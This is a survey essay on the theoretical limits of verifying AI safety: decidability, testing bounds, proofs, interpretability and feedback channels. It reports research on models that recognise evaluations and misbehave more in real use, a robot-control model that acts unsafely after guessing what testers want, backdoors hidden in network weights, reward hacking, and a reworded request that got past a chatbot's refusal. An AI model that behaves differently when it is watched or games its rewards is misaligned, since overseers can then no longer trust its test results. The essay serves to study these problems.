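An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker could try all 2^L inputs and apply a "judge function" to each output. Melo and colleagues also suggest running the judge function alongside the network and substituting a harmless default for every output that fails. Every output would then pass the judge function, but somebody would still have to write a function that recognises harm.

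An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it into a final state. They argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the input length is limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and give a harmful answer if that program has stopped by then. It always halts, but deciding whether it is harmless for every n means solving the halting problem. Language models have a maximum input length, and a counter limits how much an agent can read, so the argument applies to both.

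*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also builds the property in. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi's agent gets separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing at any of the others. In a one-round model, an agent that maximises the weighted total always waits for approval and tells the truth.

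Real agents would learn these scores imperfectly and act over many rounds, which quickly weakens the guarantee. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure is the error multiplied by several factors, one of which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round counts half as much as the one before, that factor is about a million after 20 rounds.

If an attacker may have altered the agent, whoever checks it must treat it as an unknown program. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi adds that no oversight protocol, including debate, can certify safety over an unlimited future. This does not contradict the theorems on debate, which concern one finite computation at a time.

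Nayebi states that, over a limited number of steps, a fast randomised checker can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. As stated, this is true only if fast randomised programs can solve every problem in NP, which few experts believe. Suppose the environment sends the agent random bits, and the agent misbehaves exactly when those bits solve a certain satisfiability problem. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so the checker would have to decide whether a solution exists. A weaker claim is true. A fast checker can tell a probability of zero from one of at least 1 in 1,000, because about 4,600 runs without a violation rule out the higher probability with 99 percent confidence.

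Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to Melo and colleagues that certifying one finite system is not enough if the system can change. The paper separates what is undecidable from what is only hard:

- Whether a fixed system is safe in a fixed, finite environment is decidable, but in the worst case this is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.
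- Whether it is safe in every finite environment, of any size, is undecidable. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.
- For certain kinds of self-modification, it is undecidable whether the next change will leave a system's status, safe or unsafe, as it was.

The second result doesn't apply if an operator can limit the size of the environment, because only finitely many cases are left. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the third result that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except one, so it predictably makes every safe program unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the change.

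The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification, but developers can choose which kind to allow. For instance, they could require a proof that each new version is safe before it replaces the old one. Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions like this as sacrifices because they make the system less general.

The paper also argues that a weaker system can't supervise a stronger one, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. That may be true if the supervisor has to certify everything a system could do, but in a debate, a weak judge can check a much stronger system's answer.

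### What checking would cost

A decidable question can still take far too long to answer. A network that classifies black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion checks per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. For images of 10 by 10 pixels, it would take 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest designing systems with around 2^80 possible states rather than 2^1,000,000. A million computers, each checking a billion states per second, would take 38 years to check 2^80 states.

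There are better methods than trying every input, but they also have limits. Großmann cites proofs that checking simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. For one idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, any method needs exponentially growing memory in the hardest cases.

Pérez-Acle gives a sharper bound for programs with a time limit. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. Reading the code can be faster for some programs, but not for all. A program can run the gatekeeper's own checking procedure on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict. If the procedure finishes well before the T steps are up, the program has time to do this, and the verdict is wrong. Any checker that is always much faster than running the program must therefore sometimes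 make mistakes or give no answer.

The converse and achievability results here agree up to a constant factor, so this is the most complete limit theorem in this group. In practice, if checking a program takes about as much computation in the worst case as running it, a developer may as well run it in isolation and block the forbidden operation if it comes up.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much stronger claim that machine learning cannot produce a highly capable system that is safe. Yao assumes that a capable system can represent any yes-or-no function of its inputs, that a safe system must avoid catastrophe on every input, and that the error rate society will tolerate falls towards zero as systems become more capable.

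According to one of the main theorems, which is correct, deciding whether a system is safe is as hard as deciding whether a satisfiability problem has no solution if the system takes m-bit inputs and the tolerated share of bad inputs is below 2^−m. Such a standard allows no bad inputs at all. Yao believes that this covers the standards people will demand in practice, such as one error in a billion. But 2^−30 is already less than one in a billion, so at that standard the theorem applies only to inputs of up to 29 bits. A computer that checks a billion inputs per second could test all 537 million 29-bit inputs in about half a second. For longer inputs, the standard allows some errors, and three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a system meets it.

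Several of the other proofs fail:

- Yao argues that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, because a small change can always make a safe network unsafe. But the safety margin changes continuously, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe if the change is small enough. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372 percent of 50,000 random policies, or 186, met the safety threshold. With zero volume, there should have been none.
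- To extend such results from perfect safety to near-perfect safety, Yao assumes that a looser standard admits fewer systems, when it admits more.
- Yao claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. But a technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses would work on all of them.
- Another proof uses a harmful trigger hidden by cryptography, which supposedly nobody can find. The trigger goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million tries.

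Yao gives a verbal argument, but no proof, that training for capability works against safety. Yao also assumes that only one of the functions a system could represent is safe, and calculates from this that almost none of them are. Even if safe functions are rare, this matters little, because developers don't pick functions at random. People easily write English sentences, for example, even though almost no strings of letters are English sentences.

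Yao defends the worst-case standard by arguing that a capable system will search for the rare inputs where its safeguards fail. This serious concern is also a reason not to measure safety by the share of bad inputs. A system with one bad input in 2^100 fails the test for perfect safety, though perhaps nobody will ever encounter it. Another system might meet the one-in-a-billion standard even though an attacker could find its bad inputs in an afternoon. Developers need to know how hard the bad inputs are to find and how much damage they would do. They also need to judge whole sequences of actions, since an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless.

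The sound results in this group rule out a universal checker, one that works on any system, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A company can still try to prove that its own system is safe, build only systems that it can check, or accept a low measured failure rate. Knowing how much less capable a system must be for it to be checkable would help a company choose between these options, but no theorem has yet quantified this.

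## What can testing, inspection and filtering guarantee?

A company that settles for a low failure rate still has to show that its system achieves one. The simplest way is to try the system many times and count the failures. Suppose there are none in 3,000 trials. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which is about 3 million trials for a rate of one in a million.

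Better analysis can't reduce the number of trials needed. A tester who sees only the results of random trials, and who always passes a system that never fails, must pass any system that shows no failures in its trials. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent will get through 3,000 trials without failing about 5 percent of the time. Testers who search for failures may find some much sooner, but they can't infer a failure rate from a search that finds none.

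### Software that is too reliable to test

Butler and Finelli applied this to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose a flight computer may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, ten copies running day and night would take 114,155 years on average to produce their first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed one bug after another. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

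Engineers can also write a program three times and use the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A company that has several AI models check one another should expect the same problem, because the models learn from much of the same data.

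In Butler and Finelli's view, engineers could either accept lower reliability or give up measuring it by experiment. Aviation regulators take the second option for software. They want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, but they don't require a failure rate for the software. The standard they accept, DO-178C, sets out how developers must work, with 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. They may replace some tests with proofs, such as those from Astrée. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in some cases,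 and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

AI developers can't simply copy this approach, because nobody wrote the numbers in a neural network to meet particular requirements. Even for aircraft, it only shows that the software meets its requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software behaved as specified, but the specification allowed it to push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

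AI companies do have the advantage that copies of a model are cheap to run. They could afford 30 million trials, enough to show a failure rate below one in ten million. Judging the results is harder, since one person spending a minute on each would need about 250 years of full-time work.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves that an outside auditor can pass much of the work of evaluating a model to the company without trusting it. Suppose a company states that 70 percent of its model's answers are helpful, and the auditor wants to check this to within one percentage point. Working alone, the auditor would have to judge about 10,000 answers. Instead, the auditor can collect 10,000 fresh questions, have the company judge the answers, and recheck 300 at random. To shift the result by a percentage point, the company would have to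 falsify 100 judgements, and the recheck would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

The auditor needs at least this many rechecks and fresh questions, up to constant factors. Honest disagreement is a bigger problem, because the protocols of Couteau and colleagues work only if the auditor and the company disagree, on average, by less than half the margin, which here is half a percentage point. People who rate answers for helpfulness or harm rarely agree that closely.

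### Tests that a model can recognise

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars passed in the laboratory, and researchers discovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road.

AI models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, cites an earlier study of nine leading models. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model could tell which was the test 83 percent of the time, and 95 percent when the transcripts showed an AI agent at work.

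Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on tasks that involved a hazard. When their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 percent of episodes with a single instruction, and in 6 percent of episodes where they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of the episodes with suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. Suspicion didn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, but then poured the liquid after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to.

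Experiments that change models' awareness of being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on open models' answers. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect this awareness. In a further study, models that had learned about safety tests from their training texts could behave more safely on those tests without mentioning that they were being tested.

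Evaluators already have trouble with models that recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher expects models to seem increasingly aligned whether or not they are, and thinks today's models may be the last for which good behaviour in tests is meaningful evidence of alignment.

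In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if two systems behave identically in every situation a test covers, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a simulated agent crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. Three agents pass the test: one that always avoids the lava, one that needs the guardrails to find its way, and one that takes risky short cuts whenever the guardrails are missing.

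The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present it as a universal impossibility. A second result in the paper is more useful, because it limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use, based on how well the model can tell them apart. A simple version has a short proof. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percentage points more often in use than in tests. Someone who guessed "use" whenever the model misbehaved and "test" whenever it didn't would be right 55 percent of the time if the two were equally common. So if nobody with the model's information can guess right more than 55 percent of the time, the difference can't be more than 10 points.

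This gives alignment researchers a quantity that they can at least try to measure. The present values are not reassuring. A model that can pick out the test 83 percent of the time has enough information to misbehave at least 41 percentage points more often in use than in tests, and at 95 percent the figure is at least 68. Those models had whole transcripts to read, though, and a model in the middle of a task has seen less. The requirement is extreme for rare disasters, because guaranteeing that the rate of misbehaviour in use exceeds the rate in tests by at most one in a million would require the best guesser to be right no more than 50.00005 percent of the time. The related paper *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) doesn't claim that anyone can directly measure or remove the information that gives a test away.

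Developers can make tests more realistic, or alter a model's internal signals so that it behaves more as it would in use. They can also check a random sample of real conversations after release, much as the researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Because these trials come from real use, the 3/p rule applies again as long as use stays the same. But sampling finds failures only after they have happened, which is too late for the kind Irving fears.

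### Inspecting the network

An inspector who can read a network's weights doesn't have to rely on its behaviour in tests. In principle, a program can use the weights to prove that no input in a given range will produce a forbidden output, even if the network behaves differently when observed. The obstacle is that this verification problem is NP-complete, a result Großmann cites.

The proofs concern networks built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. A few such units can encode a satisfiability problem:

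- Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each yes-or-no variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- For each condition, add a unit so that the network scores one point if the condition holds and none if it fails.
- For each variable, add two units so that the network scores a full point only if the input is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This rules out answers such as "one third yes".
- Let the output be the total score.

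The output can reach the maximum only if some combination of values meets every condition. A program that could quickly decide, for any such network, whether it can reach a given output could therefore solve satisfiability problems quickly.

As with satisfiability, verifiers do much better on practical cases than in the worst case. Each unit in a network is either on or off, and for any given combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, but a verifier can rule out most of them without trying them, by calculating limits on the values inside the network.

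*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which eight teams ran their verification tools on 25 sets of problems. The contest series has included networks of 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and image classifiers with millions of parameters, one of the largest of which had about 138 million. A typical task for a network of that size is to prove that tiny changes to one particular picture won't change its label. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

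Someone who trains a network can also deliberately hide behaviours in it that are cryptographically hard to detect, even for an inspector who can read all its weights.

### Filters and public advice

Companies also put filters around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. A filter much weaker than the model it guards has provable limits, but even a very powerful filter may lack information about who is asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for strategies to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that a coworker might do this to them, it listed the likely tactics with examples. Could an AI system give advice that helps the target but not the bully?

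Mattsson and colleagues, who include the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, study this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules and payoffs, but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. A far more powerful AI system gives advice that both can read. Mattsson and colleagues prove that these three things can't all be true:

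- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The advice is public, and both players have everything they need to interpret it.

To see why, imagine a guard who can protect only one of two vaults, which hold three gold bars and one gold bar. A thief robs one vault and gets whatever is in it, unless the guard is there. The guard's best plan is to protect the larger vault three quarters of the time, chosen at random. She then loses three quarters of a bar on average, whichever vault the thief picks. Once the thief knows that the plan uses both vaults, he can find his own best plan with one equation. If he robs the larger vault with probability q, he wants the same average haul wherever the guard stands, so 3q = 1 − q and q is one quarter. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is working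 out which ones are worth using at all. The defender's plan reveals this, and the attacker only has to solve some linear equations. (The theorem leaves out games with certain exact ties.)

The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can compute, not by what he can gain. A guard who follows the advice loses three quarters of a bar against any thief, informed or not. The danger is to guards who haven't seen the advice or can't follow it. Similarly, public instructions for fixing a security flaw mostly endanger people who don't install the fix.

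The theorem is also interesting only if these games are harder to solve than linear equations, which is an unproved assumption. Even if they are harder, ordinary computers can solve the games fairly quickly. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a version based on a harder problem, in which the defender must divide resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker then needs help to find his best strategy only if P ≠ NP.

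They also consider players who lack information rather than computing power. A treasure is in one of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets it all, and otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI system tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, but if it tells both players, each gets half again. In this game, public advice can't help the defender.

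In other games it can. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. If the AI system reveals everything, each side wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender wins three quarters of the time, and the attacker learns nothing he can use. A chatbot does something similar when it tells the worried coworker to keep notes and talk to a manager, without listing the tactics.

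But staying silent can give information away. In another of the games, which is not zero-sum, the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, so he makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. An AI system trying to help the defender will announce when she is strong, which deters the attacker. But he can then take silence as a sign of weakness and make a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5, so she would be better off without the AI system, unless it could commit in advance to saying nothing.

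The most direct way around the theorem is to stop giving everyone the same advice. Companies already do this when they release their strongest models only to approved organisations at first. A chatbot could also ask questions that a real victim could easily answer. But an attacker can pretend to be a victim, and will if the advice is worth the effort.

### Answers that come with proofs

The guarantees so far cover averages or whole networks, but a user often needs to know only whether one answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove that each of its answers is right. A simple program that people have written and understand checks the proof. As in any interactive proof, the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question. The model may fail to prove some of its right answers, and its success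 rate has to be measured as an average over many questions.

Amit and colleagues tried this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 30 and 42 it is 6. The proof consists of the numbers 3 and −2, which satisfy 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The checker verifies the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers.

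They trained small networks on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples of proofs, then rewards when the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first network is right slightly more often than the last, but its user can't tell which two answers in 1,000 are wrong. A user of the last network can rely on the 96 percent of answers that come with a proof and treat the rest with suspicion.

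Rewarding a model when a checker accepts its answer has since become a standard way to train reasoning models. Amit and colleagues believe this practice adopted their method, although researchers had already used similar rewards, such as rewarding models for writing programs that pass tests.

Software is the most promising use for such proofs, because ordinary tests miss a lot. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming problems. A quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 solutions that passed the usual tests were wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85 to 95 percent, but a careful English description didn't solve the problem.

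Models are also getting better at writing the proofs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could prove that pairs of programs do the same thing. A checker accepted 56.4 percent of the proofs, and 80 percent when the models could use its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97 percent. However, the format let models assume steps instead of proving them, and some accepted proofs consisted mostly of stated assumptions.

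All this works only where someone can define a right answer exactly, which nobody can do for good legal advice or an alignment plan.

### Explanations for coincidences

The rule of 3/p trials applies to testers who only watch what a system does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to avoid this requirement by estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the network's weights instead of from samples. Developers could then train the network until the estimate was low enough. The plan assumes that whenever a network does something very unlikely to happen by chance, something in its structure explains why.

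The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the same principle for mathematics in general. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 3s, but if 11 percent were, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

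Take a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so once in 1,024 times. One would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits manage it for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists such that:

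- for every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short explanation makes the checker accept;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation does.

If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99 percent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is roughly the claim that every satisfiability problem without a solution has a short proof that none exists. Most experts think this claim is false, so the conjecture allows the checker to accept a few circuits that it shouldn't. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

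The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics. A disproof might lead the center to give up on explaining networks in this sense. The explanations it wants don't need to make sense to people, as long as a program can use them.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center took up a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling in understanding what networks do. The center now has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. The center plans to record that structure as it forms, since the finished weights might conceal it, but how to use it in an estimate is still an open question. The center's researcher who set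 out the plan writes, "We don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand," and adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

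## How much of what people want can feedback convey?

Tests and proofs compare a system with a standard, but nobody has written down a standard for most of what people want, so developers use feedback instead. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring program, called a reward model, to many such choices and then trains the AI system to score well. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, and people make mistakes. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate limits on how much feedback can convey, as Shannon did for telephone lines.

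### An error floor

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) follows Shannon most closely. It treats the person giving feedback as a channel with two stages. The person first turns what they want into a judgement, then turns that judgement into something visible, such as a click or a rating. Each stage has a capacity, and the whole channel can carry no more than the smaller one allows.

The limit on errors comes from Fano's inequality, which information theorists often use to prove converses. Suppose that what the person wants is one of M equally likely targets, and that a learner has to guess which one from feedback that carries at most C bits:

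- Before the feedback, the learner's uncertainty is log₂ M bits. Afterwards, at least log₂ M − C bits remain.
- Suppose the learner's guess is wrong with probability p. A helper who knew the target could remove the remaining uncertainty by saying whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit, and naming the target if it is wrong, which takes at most log₂ M bits. On average, the helper needs at most 1 + p log₂ M bits.
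- The helper can't remove the uncertainty with fewer bits than it contains, so 1 + p log₂ M must be at least log₂ M − C.

Rearranging this gives the floor:

p ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 2²⁰ targets (about a million) and 5 bits of feedback, the learner must be wrong at least 1 − 6/20 = 70 percent of the time. A bigger model or a better training method can't change this. The actual error rate can be close to this minimum. For example, if feedback names the target a quarter of the time and is otherwise blank, it carries 5 bits on average, and the learner fails 75 percent of the time.

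A wrong guess can still be close to the target, so Cao multiplies the lower bound on the probability of a wrong guess by the smallest error such a guess can cause. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and with 5 bits of feedback the learner will get the exact ranking wrong at least 72 percent of the time. But two different rankings may disagree about only one of the 45 pairs of items, so Cao's construction shows only that the learner will misorder at least 1.6 percent of pairs on average.

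### Asking more than once

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below the floor, because the formula doesn't contain the number of labels. This follows from the model's setup, in which each piece of feedback concerns a new target and the learner has to guess that target from that piece alone. Feedback about other targets adds no information, however much of it there is.

A company that trains a chatbot asks many questions about the same target. If the answers contain independent mistakes and each carries up to 5 bits, the floor falls quickly:

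| Answers about the same target | Information (at most) | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 70% |
| 2 | 10 bits | 45% |
| 3 | 15 bits | 20% |
| 4 | 20 bits | none |

Four answers can be enough if every target has a 20-digit binary number and the person reports five digits at a time. The theorem can also be used to find the minimum amount of feedback needed for a given error rate. If it took a million bits to describe what people want, and each comparison supplied one bit, a learner would need at least 900,000 comparisons to identify the target 90 percent of the time. A language model has also learned a great deal about people from its training text before it gets any feedback. If that had already narrowed the million targets to 256, the minimum error after a single 5-bit answer would be 25 percent.

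The floor remains if the raters' mistakes aren't independent. If all raters overlook the same kind of flaw, the fourth answer may only repeat information from the first, and the total stays near 5 bits. The separately written programs that failed on the same inputs had this problem too. To apply the theorem, a company would need to know how much each further answer adds. Cao reports no measurement of the capacity and leaves it to future work.

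Shannon also proved that some code comes close to capacity. Cao has no such result, but does give an upper limit on the error, equal to the training error plus a penalty. If the penalty is calculated from the channel's capacity C, it is at least √(C/2), with C measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For a capacity of 5 bits, the penalty is at least 1.3, so the upper limit is at least 130 percent and doesn't constrain the error rate, which can't exceed 100 percent anyway.

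### Other claimed limits

The main theorem in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) states that a system that learns only from human signals always falls short of the best possible performance by some positive amount, even with unlimited data. But one of the theorem's assumptions is that the systems human raters score highest are worse than the best system by at least that amount. Such a gap may well exist for many tasks, but the proof doesn't establish it for any.

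Some human errors leave no gap between what people want and what a learner can infer from their feedback. If raters give the wrong label 20 percent of the time at random, a learner with enough data will still find the right label, because raters give it 80 percent of the time. One of the paper's six versions of the theorem is false as stated. Under that version, ratings lead to a worse choice whenever their bias differs between options, but raters who overrate the best option will still choose it.

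The experiments don't help much either. On real preference data, the reward models picked the answer that people had preferred less than half the time, which is worse than chance. A test that added an outside signal was more useful. Scores based on human supervision alone picked the right solution to a school maths problem over a wrong one 70 percent of the time. Giving equal weight to a check against the known answer raised this to 98 percent. That is hardly surprising, but it shows that the claim doesn't extend to an AI system that can run a program and see whether it works, because such a system isn't limited to what its raters know.

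In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that no specification of harm can be complete, because harm is external to the specification. The short proof assumes its conclusion, because it takes "external" to mean that harm contains information the specification lacks. Being external doesn't otherwise imply this, since a speed limit is external to a car and the car can store it completely. Young's example from medicine is more persuasive than the theorem. A hospital can treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm, a disagreement that a longer specification wouldn't resolve.

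*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies communication between agents with different amounts of memory. An agent with more memory can tell apart many situations that look the same to an agent with little memory. In one small simulated world, the agent with more memory distinguished 781 kinds of history and the other distinguished 289. If all kinds were equally common, the agent with more memory would have to send about log₂(781/289) = 1.4 bits per step to make up for the difference, and in simulations the errors fell sharply near that rate. When agents met some kinds much more often than others, the required rate was up to 19 times lower.

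For a person and an AI system, the two numbers would be how many kinds of situation each can distinguish. Nobody knows either number, and Nixon concedes that the theory gives no computable bound for real systems until someone can estimate them. The theorem is also about the number of bits that the more capable agent sends to the less capable one, whereas feedback goes from the person to the AI system.

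### Getting everyone to agree

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective scores each of D possible situations from 0 to 1. The agents have different information about which situation they are in, and may start from different beliefs. They announce the scores they expect and learn from each other's announcements. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a chance of failure below δ.

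For example, a doctor who has examined a patient and an AI assistant that has read the patient's records might both estimate how well a treatment will work. When the doctor announces a low estimate, the assistant can rule out any examination findings that would have led to a high one. The assistant then announces a new estimate, the doctor learns from it, and they continue until their estimates are close.

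Nayebi first assumes that the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and want to agree. Leaving out constant factors, the main bounds are:

- Lower bound: for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs at least M N² log(1/ε) bits.
- Upper bound: the agents can always agree within M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, even if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low".

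The lower and upper bounds are far apart. With 10 objectives, 5 agents, a million situations, and ε and δ both 0.1, the lower bound is about 830 bits, roughly a short text message. The upper bound is about 800 billion messages.

Nayebi proves a higher lower bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. Agents using these protocols need at least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. Nayebi describes the upper bound as tight for this class, up to an added term, but in this example that term makes up nearly all of the upper bound. Even with ν = 1, the lower bound is about 250 million bits, and the upper bound is about 3,000 times higher.

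The size of the task matters because the agents don't start with the same beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) contrasts this with an earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson, which shows that two agents who do start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many situations there are. For the same ε and δ, that is about 1,000 messages.

Nayebi concludes from these bounds that encoding all human values is intractable, and so advises aiming for only a few. The general lower bound only weakly supports this conclusion, because it grows in proportion to the number of objectives. For two agents and a million objectives, it is about 13 million bits, or less than two megabytes. Communication becomes intractable only if there are exponentially many objectives, such as a separate one for every possible situation. The bound also describes a worst case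 in which learning about one objective reveals nothing about the others. Human values are more connected, so someone who learns that a friend hates being lied to can guess how the friend feels about broken promises.

The agents in this model also score each situation by the same rule and disagree only about which situation they are in. The model covers a system that doesn't know what people value only if those values are treated as part of the situation, which makes D much larger.

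Agents with limited computing power do much worse. For two agents with shared beliefs, one objective and the very loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi calculates that one particular protocol may take far more steps than there are atoms in the universe, though another protocol might take fewer.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ by ν, they may need about 1/ν samples. In the hardest case, ν shrinks exponentially with D. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large task. The sampling bound is sound and resembles the 3/p rule for testers.

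But a system only hacks its reward if it reaches a situation where the ratings are wrong and exploits the error. With just 100 situations, the beliefs in the hardest case differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, a difference nobody would come across by accident. Training might push a system towards it, but the proof doesn't model training. Nayebi's practical advice holds even if reward hacking isn't inevitable. Developers can't cover every situation evenly, so they should concentrate their feedback on those where a mistake would be dangerous.

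### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy hoping to win, may want money but misjudge the odds, or may want to lose money and be acting rationally. Watching them buy more tickets won't show which explanation is right.

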